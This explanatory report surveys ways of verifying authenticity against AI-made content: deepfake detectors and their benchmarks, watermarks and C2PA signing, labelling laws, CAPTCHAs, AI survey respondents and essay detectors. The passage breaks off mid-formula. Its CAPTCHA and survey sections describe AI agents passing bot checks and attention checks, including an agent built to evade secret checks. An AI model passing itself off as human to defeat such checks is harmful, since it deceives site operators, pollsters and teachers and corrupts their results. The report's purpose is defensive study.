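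Telephone networks could use reputation in the same way, because a few companies carry most of the illegal calls. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) cites an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX in which 25 carriers, out of nearly 11,000 providers in the FCC's database, accounted for 80% of these calls. Some providers have little reason to refuse them because they earn money from every call. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for an A grade, along with rules that would make providers vet the companies whose calls they accept and refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. Another proposal, described in the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, would give operators of older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another way of authenticating calls. Until then, a carrier that wants to avoid a bad reputation can still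 send its calls by a route that removes the signature.

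## Fake images and video in public debate

An email filter can look up the record of the domain that sent a message. A picture on social media may have passed through dozens of accounts, and viewers often cannot tell who made it. They and their software must then judge it from the picture alone, unless its maker attached a mark or a signed record of its origin.

### How a deepfake detector learns

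Developers train a detector on images that they have already labelled as real or fake. For each image, the detector calculates p, the probability that the image is fake. If y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real image, training adjusts the detector to reduce the average of

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

A fake that the detector rates at p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, while one that it rates at p = 0.1 adds about 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore cause the largest corrections.

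The formula does not specify what a fake looks like, so a detector can reduce its loss with any feature that separates real from fake, including accidental differences in how the two groups were collected. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* mentions a standard collection of millions of images in which differences in compression and size distorted the results. A detector that has learned such a shortcut scores well on that collection but fails elsewhere.

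Detectors also learn real traces of AI generation, but newer generators leave different traces, as with fake video calls. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 126,600 real images and as many fakes from 26 generators, almost all recent. Most of the 15 published detectors they tried were right about half the time, no better than chance. Many labelled nearly everything as real, including one that recognised 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the fakes. After retraining on 12,660 of the images, detectors scored between 55% and 88.5%. The training set included examples from all 26 generators, so these scores do not show how well the detectors would handle images from a new generator.

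Compression causes a separate problem because platforms shrink and recompress uploads, which discards the fine detail that holds many of the traces. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with images from 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration, such as blurring and compression. The contest ranked its 20 finalists by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The winner scored 0.997 on untouched images and 0.972 on altered ones. The ninth-placed team scored 0.995 on untouched images but only 0.834 on altered ones.

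### Laboratory scores and media from the internet

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had come across online in 2024. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists, and the rest from posts that X users had flagged. The collection held 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of open-source detectors fell from its level on laboratory data by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

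The best commercial detectors did better, with 78% accuracy on video and 82% on images. Chandra and colleagues used the agreement between their labellers to estimate that a trained analyst would get at least 90% right. People often submitted media because they could not judge it themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than the media in a typical feed.

The commercial lead was small. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reached 81% by tuning a simple open-source detector more carefully. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (BitMind, 2026) reported an AUC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos, slightly above the best commercial scores from 2024. BitMind, a company, refreshes its training data through an ongoing competition in which some participants generate fakes and others detect them. Later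 versions of its detector raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video on media from generators that an older version had never seen. Retraining helps, but when BitMind set its video detector to flag only 1% of genuine clips from the 2024 collection, it caught 24% of the fakes.

A harder test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), followed in October 2026. It contained 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Two of the researchers had been on the team that won the contest run by Gushchin and colleagues. The best of the 24 detectors reached 79% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on fakes and on real photographs. For 37% of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real.

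The table compares scores on older or untouched media with scores on newer, circulating or altered media.

| Test | Detector | Older or untouched media | Newer, circulating or altered media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, video (AUC) | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Chandra and colleagues, images (AUC) | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Gushchin and colleagues, images (AUC) | Contest winner | 0.997 | 0.972 |
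| Yu and colleagues, images (balanced accuracy) | PE-518 | 95% | 61% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, scored highest in the October test, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. If 1% of the pictures in a feed were fake, about 28% of those it flagged would be fake. General-purpose models can draw on knowledge of events. One judged a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames to be fake partly because the sign had survived the fire. They also use captions and visible marks, and when the researchers cropped these out of 126 images, the models' average detection rate fell by 12.8 percentage points.

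Small edits were the hardest to catch. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. No detector both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

### How well people do

A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People identified deepfakes with an average accuracy of 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Accuracy was 57.3% for video and 53.2% for images. Training with feedback, help from software and similar aids raised average accuracy to about 65%.

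Those papers mostly tested older fakes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used silent five-second fakes of one person speaking, made with seven recent video generators. An estimated 118 students recognised 52.6% of these fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. In two collections of older fakes, they recognised 74.5% and 69.8%.

Participants could not tell one generator's clips from real footage. They called its clips fake 25.2% of the time and real clips fake 24.0% of the time. Some software did fairly well on that generator, with an AUC of up to 0.84, although the best detector reached only about 0.70 on the whole collection. People and detectors tended to fail on the same cloned voices, as described earlier, but here they partly failed on different fakes, so software could add something to a viewer's judgement.

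### What a watermark proves

Google's watermark for AI output is called SynthID. Real watermarking systems use neural networks, but a simple example shows how a hidden pattern can identify a picture's source. Suppose a generator makes 100 patches of a picture very slightly lighter or darker, following a secret list. In a picture without the watermark, about 50 patches will match the list by chance, and the probability that 80 or more match is below one in a billion. A checker that requires 80 matches will therefore almost never flag a genuine photograph as AI-generated.

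The mark can also survive moderate damage. If resizing scrambles 40 of the 100 patches, the other 60 still match and about half of the scrambled ones match by luck, for a total of about 80. If it scrambles 80 patches, only about 60 match, and nearly 3% of unmarked pictures reach 60 by chance. A checker would have to accept many more false alarms to catch such a file.

A valid watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool produced or altered the picture. It does not show that the picture is misleading, because a charity's illustration and a forged news photograph can carry the same mark. A picture without a mark may be genuine, may come from a tool that doesn't add one, or may have lost its mark.

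### What a signed record proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A camera, editing program or AI tool that follows it does the following:

1. It calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the picture.
2. It writes a record containing the hash and facts such as the device, the time and any edits.
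3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches both to the file.

A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a public key that a recognised authority has certified. Each later program can add its own signed entry.

A watermark is embedded in the picture and carries little information. A C2PA record can hold a full history, but it is usually stored in the file's metadata and is lost when a platform strips that metadata. A valid record shows that whoever held the key vouched for the file in that state. If the signature fails, someone changed the file after signing or the record is faulty. A missing record proves as little as a missing watermark, because most genuine pictures have none.

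A valid camera signature doesn't rule out a fake, because someone can photograph a fake image on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a check for this that tests whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat display.

### Adoption by late 2026

Apple joined the camera makers in September 2026 with Reference Image, a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple gave an advance briefing to Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, who worked on the C2PA standard's guiding principles. According to his article *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026), the sensor signs its raw data before any software can change it, and the phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure. If the owner later wants a verifiable copy, Apple's servers check both signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture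 and sign the result. Anything the owner erased from the ordinary photo is still visible in the reference copy.

All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so the signature does not reveal who took a picture, which protects photographers in dangerous places. Even with this very strict form of signing, Apple keeps a detector as a second line of defence. An AI model judges whether the raw data look like the output of Apple's sensors, and Apple can revoke every image from a sensor that drifts too far.

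Coverage is still patchy at each stage of a picture's life:

- **Cameras.** Google's Pixel phones attach C2PA records. Sony's signatures cover still images but not video. On 2 December 2026 Sony extended its service to individual photographers, who can now share verification results as web reports, according to Pageau (2026), in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*. Apple's mode is off unless the owner chooses it.
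- **AI tools.** Google and OpenAI use C2PA, and Google adds SynthID. Many models that anyone can download and run add no reliable mark.
- **Platforms.** TikTok uses C2PA. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of its origin. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, still described platforms' labelling as inconsistent a year later.

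### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels affect belief, but not always in the right direction. In 2023 Feng and colleagues showed social media posts with provenance information to 595 people in Britain and the United States. The information made them trust deceptive pictures less, especially when it showed that a picture combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest pictures. Incomplete records will be common as long as some programs that handle a picture do not support the standard.

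Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in two experiments with 4,976 British and American participants that an "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. The experiments used written headlines, so the result may differ for pictures, but in any medium a label about how something was made is a poor guide to whether it is true.

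A deepfake can sway people even when they believe a warning that it is fake. In experiments that Clark and Lewandowsky published in 2026, participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Many of those who believed a warning about the clip still let the confession influence their judgement of the person.

Labels may also make unlabelled items more believable. Pennycook and colleagues found this in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. If viewers come to expect a label on every fake, they will be more likely to believe a fake from a tool that adds no mark.

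### Why hardening protects little here

No system can hold back a belief as a bank can hold back a payment, but a viewer could adopt a personal rule of disbelieving anything unsigned. How well the rule works depends on how many honest people sign. Let p be the share of all pictures that are fake and q the share of genuine pictures with a valid signature, and assume that no fake has one. The share of unsigned pictures that are fake is then

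p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If 1% of pictures are fake and 10% of genuine ones are signed, 1.1% of unsigned pictures are fake, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. The figure rises to 9% if 90% of genuine pictures are signed, and to about 50% only if 99% are. Below that level, a rule of rejecting unsigned material would mostly reject genuine material, including footage from bystanders with old phones and from people who avoid signatures for their own safety.

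Organisations can go further because they control which images they accept. A newspaper can require its own photographers to submit signed files, and an insurer can require customers to photograph damage through its app. These rules protect the newspaper's pages and the insurer's payments, but they do not protect the newspaper's readers from fake images on a platform that accepts images from any source.

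### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the law professors Chesney and Citron named a side effect of deepfakes the *liar's dividend*. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite a case from 2025, when President Trump said a video from the White House was AI-generated after his staff had said it was real. The tactic is older than generative AI. Gregory recalls that WITNESS and its partners began building tools for verifiable video about 15 years ago, partly because people were claiming that real footage from Syria was false.

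The best test of the tactic is a set of five survey experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The false claim worked when people had read a written report of the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen a video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video evidence may have become easier to deny since. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, participants called nearly a quarter of the genuine clips fake without any politician prompting them.

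Deepfakes can reduce trust in news even among people they don't deceive. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 people in Britain, Vaccari and Chadwick found that a deepfake of Barack Obama left more viewers uncertain than deceived, and that the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

Detectors can add to the problem by flagging real footage as fake. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested published detectors on 2,632 real clips of speeches, protests, briefings and legislatures. The detectors' thresholds were meant to allow 5% false alarms, but the detectors wrongly flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the clips. A politician who wanted to deny a real recording would have a fair chance of finding a detector that flagged it as fake.

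Signed capture works better against the liar's dividend than against deepfakes, because the person with the genuine recording has every reason to keep its signature. The Japanese article *AI Disinformation Spreading in Ukraine* (Kodera, 2026) reports that people first expected C2PA to expose fakes, but in wartime Ukraine, where the public broadcaster faces AI disinformation, its main value is becoming proof that real footage is real. However, a witness who did not switch on signing before recording cannot add a signature once the footage is disputed.

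### Influence operations

A covert influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Much of its material is ordinary text or genuine pictures, so a deepfake detector or a label may not expose the operation. Investigators instead study who controls the accounts and how those accounts behave. OpenAI, which can see how people use ChatGPT, wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour rather than single exchanges with a model.

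On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

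In both campaigns, the most effective deception was about the source. An outlet that published one of the invented journalists might have found nothing wrong with the article, but it could have checked the writer's identity before accepting any work. That would make one route into the news harder to exploit. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described another Russian campaign, in which accounts promoted a self-described expert community supposedly based in Israel.

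Campaign operators can leave evidence in their requests to AI models. In one campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several platforms and had it polish work reports that disclosed some of their security precautions. A detector examining only the AI-edited picture that one suspicious account posted on X would have missed this evidence.

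This method has limits too. The company sees only what happens on its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that operators may use several AI models at different stages of their work. If they run a model on their own computers, no AI company can see how they use it. Banned operators can also open new accounts, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence or OpenAI's judgement of how far each campaign reached.

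### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI openly on a much larger scale. By one count, reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, they spent that amount in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups ran about 90% of the ads.

By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, Fortune reported that month. The uses ranged from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, so the figure includes both harmless and serious omissions. The true share without disclosure was higher if the researchers failed to recognise AI in some undisclosed videos.

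Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In an experiment that Brennen and colleagues at New York University published in 2024, viewers thought less of a candidate whose advertisement carried an AI label, and the label on an attack advertisement hurt the attacker more than the target. A rule that relies on campaigns to label their own advertisements therefore puts those that comply at a disadvantage to rivals that break it.

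### Labelling duties in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets two main duties for synthetic media. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. This disclosure duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical works, and people acting privately are exempt, including many who post fakes.

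The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. A law that came into force in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of these duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, notes that nobody has to label content published before 2 August.

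The United States has no equivalent federal rule, and state laws vary:

- **AI tools.** California's AI Transparency Act, whose start date legislators moved to 2 August 2026, applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that checks for the marks.
- **Platforms and cameras.** Under the same California law, large platforms must show users any provenance data they find from January 2027. Makers of new cameras and phones must offer a hidden provenance mark from 2028.
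- **Advertising.** New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers since June 2026.
- **Elections.** By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Most require a disclosure on deceptive depictions of candidates, often only in the weeks before a vote, while a few states prohibit some deepfakes outright.

The election laws do not cover many of the advertisements that the Wesleyan researchers counted, because an AI-made street scene does not depict a candidate. The laws also face First Amendment challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge in California ruled against two such state laws. One would have required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and the judge found that it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted the distribution of deceptive election material,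 and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment.

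## CAPTCHAs, online surveys and student essays

Labelling laws require the makers of synthetic media to label it. Websites, pollsters and teachers long managed without such rules because a solved puzzle, a sensible answer or a coherent essay seemed to prove that a person had produced it. AI can now produce all three cheaply. Websites, pollsters and teachers can either look for subtler signs of AI, or stop relying on the output and verify in some other way who produced it.

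### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, which could otherwise open fake accounts, post spam or copy the site's contents in bulk. The name stands for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". CAPTCHAs have been in wide use since about 2003. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) describes an arms race that has made them harder for people as well as for bots.

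Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted letters, which people could then read better than software. By 2023 software was better. According to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), people read distorted text with 50% to 85% accuracy, while bots scored between 85% and 100%, mostly above 96%. Bots were also faster on almost every kind of test, though times on picture puzzles were close, at 18 seconds for people and 17.5 for bots.

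General-purpose AI models at first struggled with newer puzzles that involve dragging, ordered clicks or reasoning. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles, far more than any of the AI agents it tested, which are models that operate a web browser by themselves. In December, *COGNITION* (2025) found that AI models solved 42.3% of CAPTCHAs on the first try on average. At that rate, a model given three independent tries would succeed at least once 81% of the time.

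*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and the weakest agent 9%. Scores fell when the researchers cluttered the page, made the puzzles harder or also checked whether the agent's actions were consistent with solving the puzzle properly. The puzzles differ from those in the 2025 tests, so the 90% is not directly comparable with people's 93.3%. Developers have released stronger models since.

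A CAPTCHA puzzle is useful only if nearly everyone can solve it and machines cannot. Harder puzzles shut out people who already struggle with them, so website operators have begun to use other evidence that a visitor is human.

One replacement for puzzles is Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visit a hidden risk score between 0 and 1, based on how the visitor interacts with the site. The site's owner decides what to do about low scores. The score saves people time, but it still relies on detecting bots, and it requires collecting data about every visitor. Someone with a low score may be unable to use the site and never learn why.

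Another replacement is device attestation, in which a chip in a phone signs a statement that the phone and its software are genuine. In April 2026 Google announced a successor to reCAPTCHA that can ask a suspicious visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. Skill at puzzles does not help a program produce the phone's signature. However, the signature provides no evidence about who or what uses the website afterwards.

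On Android, the check requires Google's Play Services software. CyberInsider reports that critics object to how this affects users of privacy-focused versions of Android, such as GrapheneOS, and heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* raises the same problem. Google calls the phone check experimental and still offers picture and audio challenges to people who cannot complete it. While those alternatives remain, the check protects a site no better than they do. Removing them would exclude anyone without a compatible phone.

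### How many survey respondents are machines?

Researchers often recruit survey participants from opt-in panels, whose members sign up online and typically earn a dollar or so per survey. Some members answer at random or invent a profile to qualify. To filter them out, researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI respondent could pass these checks. For each trial, Westwood gave the AI, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model, an invented age, education, income, home state and political party. Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, and the AI made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Its answers were also consistent with one another. The rent it reported rose with its invented income, and when it posed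 as someone over 65, it reported having grown-up children and spending no time at children's sports events. A typical survey cost about five cents to complete and paid $1.50.

A few such respondents could change the result of a close poll. Westwood collected seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. A one-point lead in a poll of that size is about 16 people. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led.

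The 99.8% figure measures the quality of the AI's answers, not whether a survey company would have let it in. To save time, Westwood collected most answers directly from the model instead of having it operate a survey page. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood never tested whether an AI could join a panel, build up a credible history and escape the company's monitoring. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's writers works for the survey platform Prolific, and another has advised the company.

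Prolific's own research found few AI respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. The researchers therefore suspected that the flagged responses came from older, cruder bots. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders cannot test its detector.

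*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) independently compared 12 AI checks by testing them on AI agents, participants from seven platforms and 211 people who took the survey in person. Some checks were useless as evidence of AI because more than 16% of the in-person group failed them. Five checks rarely flagged people and often caught ordinary commercial agents. Every such agent failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4% of the people surveyed in person. On the platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk.

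Some of those failures are false alarms. If a is the share of respondents who are AI, f the false alarm rate and F the share who fail, and the checks catch every AI, then

F = a + (1 − a)f, so a = (F − f) / (1 − f).

With f = 2.4%, the estimates are about 4% for Prolific and 40% for Mechanical Turk. The Prolific estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates are too high if people at home paste text or look up answers more than supervised people do, and too low if some AI passed.

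The timing and rhythm of typing gave the best single check. Together, the five checks also caught all six agents that independent experts built without knowing the survey's contents. An expert who knew every check built an agent that passed the four it attempted, but the agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. The checks therefore depend on secrecy and on the cost of AI, which is falling. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep varying the checks.

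### Choosing respondents instead of screening them

Pollsters can also try to verify respondents' identities. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared three screening methods using 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. The first used trap questions about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. The second was a commercial service that screened people automatically with test questions and data about their devices. The third asked for a name and address and kept only respondents who matched a national file of registered voters.

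Mercer judged the result partly by how many of the remaining respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which hardly any honest person would do.

| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said "yes" to 10 or more questions | Gave a problematic written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Automated screening | 48% | 2% | 5% |
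| Match to voter file | 64% | 12% | about 12% |

The identity check made the sample worse. About half of the respondents refused to give their details, and only 3% of those who refused showed the suspicious pattern of "yes" answers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else. Most of the bogus respondents were probably careless or dishonest people, since Mercer's team classed only 1% of the written answers as probably AI.

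Random sampling avoids the problem because the pollster chooses whom to invite. Pew Research Center draws home addresses at random from a national list and sends letters to them, so nobody can volunteer. Its *Q&A* estimates that someone running five AI accounts in opt-in panels, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could in theory earn $30,000 a month. Cheating with AI on Pew's panel would bring in about $22 a month, because each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, at about $11 each. Panel members can still use AI to write their answers, but they cannot open more accounts.

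A British case shows the difference between the two methods. In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, reported a revival in churchgoing, especially among the young, based on YouGov polls. YouGov later said that apparently fraudulent respondents had made the research unreliable, and the charity retracted its report on 26 March 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects addresses at random, had shown no revival. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 5% of adults in the 2025 survey attended a Christian service weekly, down from 8% in 2018, and 4% of those under 35 did. YouGov has not publicly tied the fraud to AI, but random selection protects against fraud with or without AI.

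This protection is expensive. The Scottish Government's *Long term survey strategy* cites an estimate for a British food survey of about £130 per face-to-face interview, compared with about £30 per response when people receive an invitation and mostly answer online. Interviewing in person nearly eliminates concern about AI respondents, as Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public opinion trends in American society*, but fewer people now agree to take part. The response rate of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, fell from 70% in 1976 to 33% for face-to-face interviews in 2024. Its estimate of that year's presidential vote was off by about 5.7 points, and opt-in polls generally did as well as random samples or better. Druckman and colleagues judge that random samples remain more accurate for most other purposes, and a pollster has to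 weigh that accuracy against the price.

### Detecting AI-written essays

Language models tend to choose probable words, and many detectors look for this. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n),

where n is the number of words and each p is the probability that a language model gives to that word after the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A low value suggests a machine. *Style as a Confound* (2026) groups 13 public detectors by whether they use word statistics of this kind, compare probabilities from language models, or learn from labelled examples of human and AI text.

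Text written in a second language often has low perplexity too. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English-proficiency essays by Chinese students, and nearly 98% of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors rarely misjudged essays by native speakers, as *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts. OpenAI withdrew its detector the same year, after it caught only 26% of AI text in tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

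The leading commercial detectors now do much better on whole essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT's release, and very few received an "AI" label. False alarms rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, for text that seems partly human and partly AI, and GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they accepted less certain verdicts as well. A student who uses AI to polish a paragraph produces this kind of mixed text, so a university that wants to catch such use has to accept more false accusations.

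The evidence on second-language writers is less settled. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied to Liang and colleagues that its tool showed a significant gap for these writers only on texts under its 300-word minimum. This claim is about Turnitin's own product, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which reports Turnitin's reply, also describes anecdotal evidence that both detectors and people mistake autistic writers' work for AI output.

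Even a low error rate produces many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, noting that a 1% false alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted in a year. A student who writes 40 essays during a degree, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 33% chance of at least one. A flagged student has little to argue against, because an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, while a plagiarism report shows the copied source.

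### The limit on any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that there is a limit to how well even an ideal detector can perform. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate t against false alarm rate f, which is the same measure as the AUC used for the image detectors.

The ceiling depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. If h(x) and m(x) are the probabilities that a person and a model produce the text x, then

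TV = ½ × the sum of |h(x) − m(x)| over all possible texts.

TV is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both. A detector's two rates can never differ by more than this distance, so t ≤ f + TV. On the graph, the curve must stay below that line, which leaves out a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV in the corner of a square with area 1. Therefore

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

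If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine essays is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. A teacher who accepts false alarms on 1% of human essays could then catch at most 21% of machine essays. As models' writing becomes more like human writing, TV shrinks and the AUROC limit falls. Watermarking raises TV, but only for text from models whose makers use it.

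Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a small difference becomes easy to detect with enough text. Suppose a certain sentence pattern appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of people's. For a single sentence, TV is 0.2 and checking for the pattern gives an AUROC of 0.60. If sentences are independent, counting the pattern gives an AUROC of about 0.81 across 10 sentences and more than 0.99 across 100.

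Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about the evidence available to a detector. If TV is exactly zero, more text never helps, but any real difference becomes detectable with enough text. The harder question for a university is whether sentences are independent, because those in one essay share a writer's habits. A student who naturally uses the pattern in 60% of sentences would look more like a machine with every extra page. Longer samples therefore make detectors more accurate on average, but also more confident in some false accusations.

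### Supervised exams, oral exams and drafts

Teachers can't be relied on to notice AI work unaided. In *A Real-World Test of Artificial Intelligence Infiltration of a University Examinations System* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI answers to unsupervised psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who were unaware of the test, did not flag 94% of the submissions, and the AI answers earned higher grades on average than real students' answers.

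A supervised exam keeps AI models out of the room, so the quality of their writing no longer matters. Invigilators still have to look for hidden devices, but that is a much narrower task than judging whether AI wrote an essay. The university has to pay for rooms and staff, and it gives up testing some skills, since students can't spend three weeks researching a question and revising their answer in a two-hour exam.

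In an oral exam, a teacher asks students to explain and defend their work. At 15 minutes each, examining 200 students takes 50 hours of staff time, or 100 if a second examiner attends to keep the marking fair, in addition to the time spent marking any written work. Marking can't be anonymous, and students who are nervous or speaking a second language may do worse than their understanding deserves. To save time, a teacher could question a random tenth of the class after each essay, which would take five hours per essay. A student who wrote ten essays would then have a 65% chance of being questioned at least once.

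Some teachers mark plans and drafts as well as the finished essay. Students get comments while they can still use them, but each extra stage adds marking time, and a model could still write the drafts done at home. If students write part of their drafts in class, the drafts are stronger evidence that the work is their own. A teacher can also keep the take-home essay for practice and give marks only for supervised work, which removes most of the reason to cheat.

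### Proving that a user is a unique person

A website cannot supervise its visitors in person, as in an exam hall, but it could limit each person to one account, much as Pew's panel does. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose that an issuer, such as a government, check that someone is a real person and give them at most one digital credential.

In one such design, the person's phone holds a secret key, k, and calculates a different pseudonym for each website:

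pseudonym = F(k, website),

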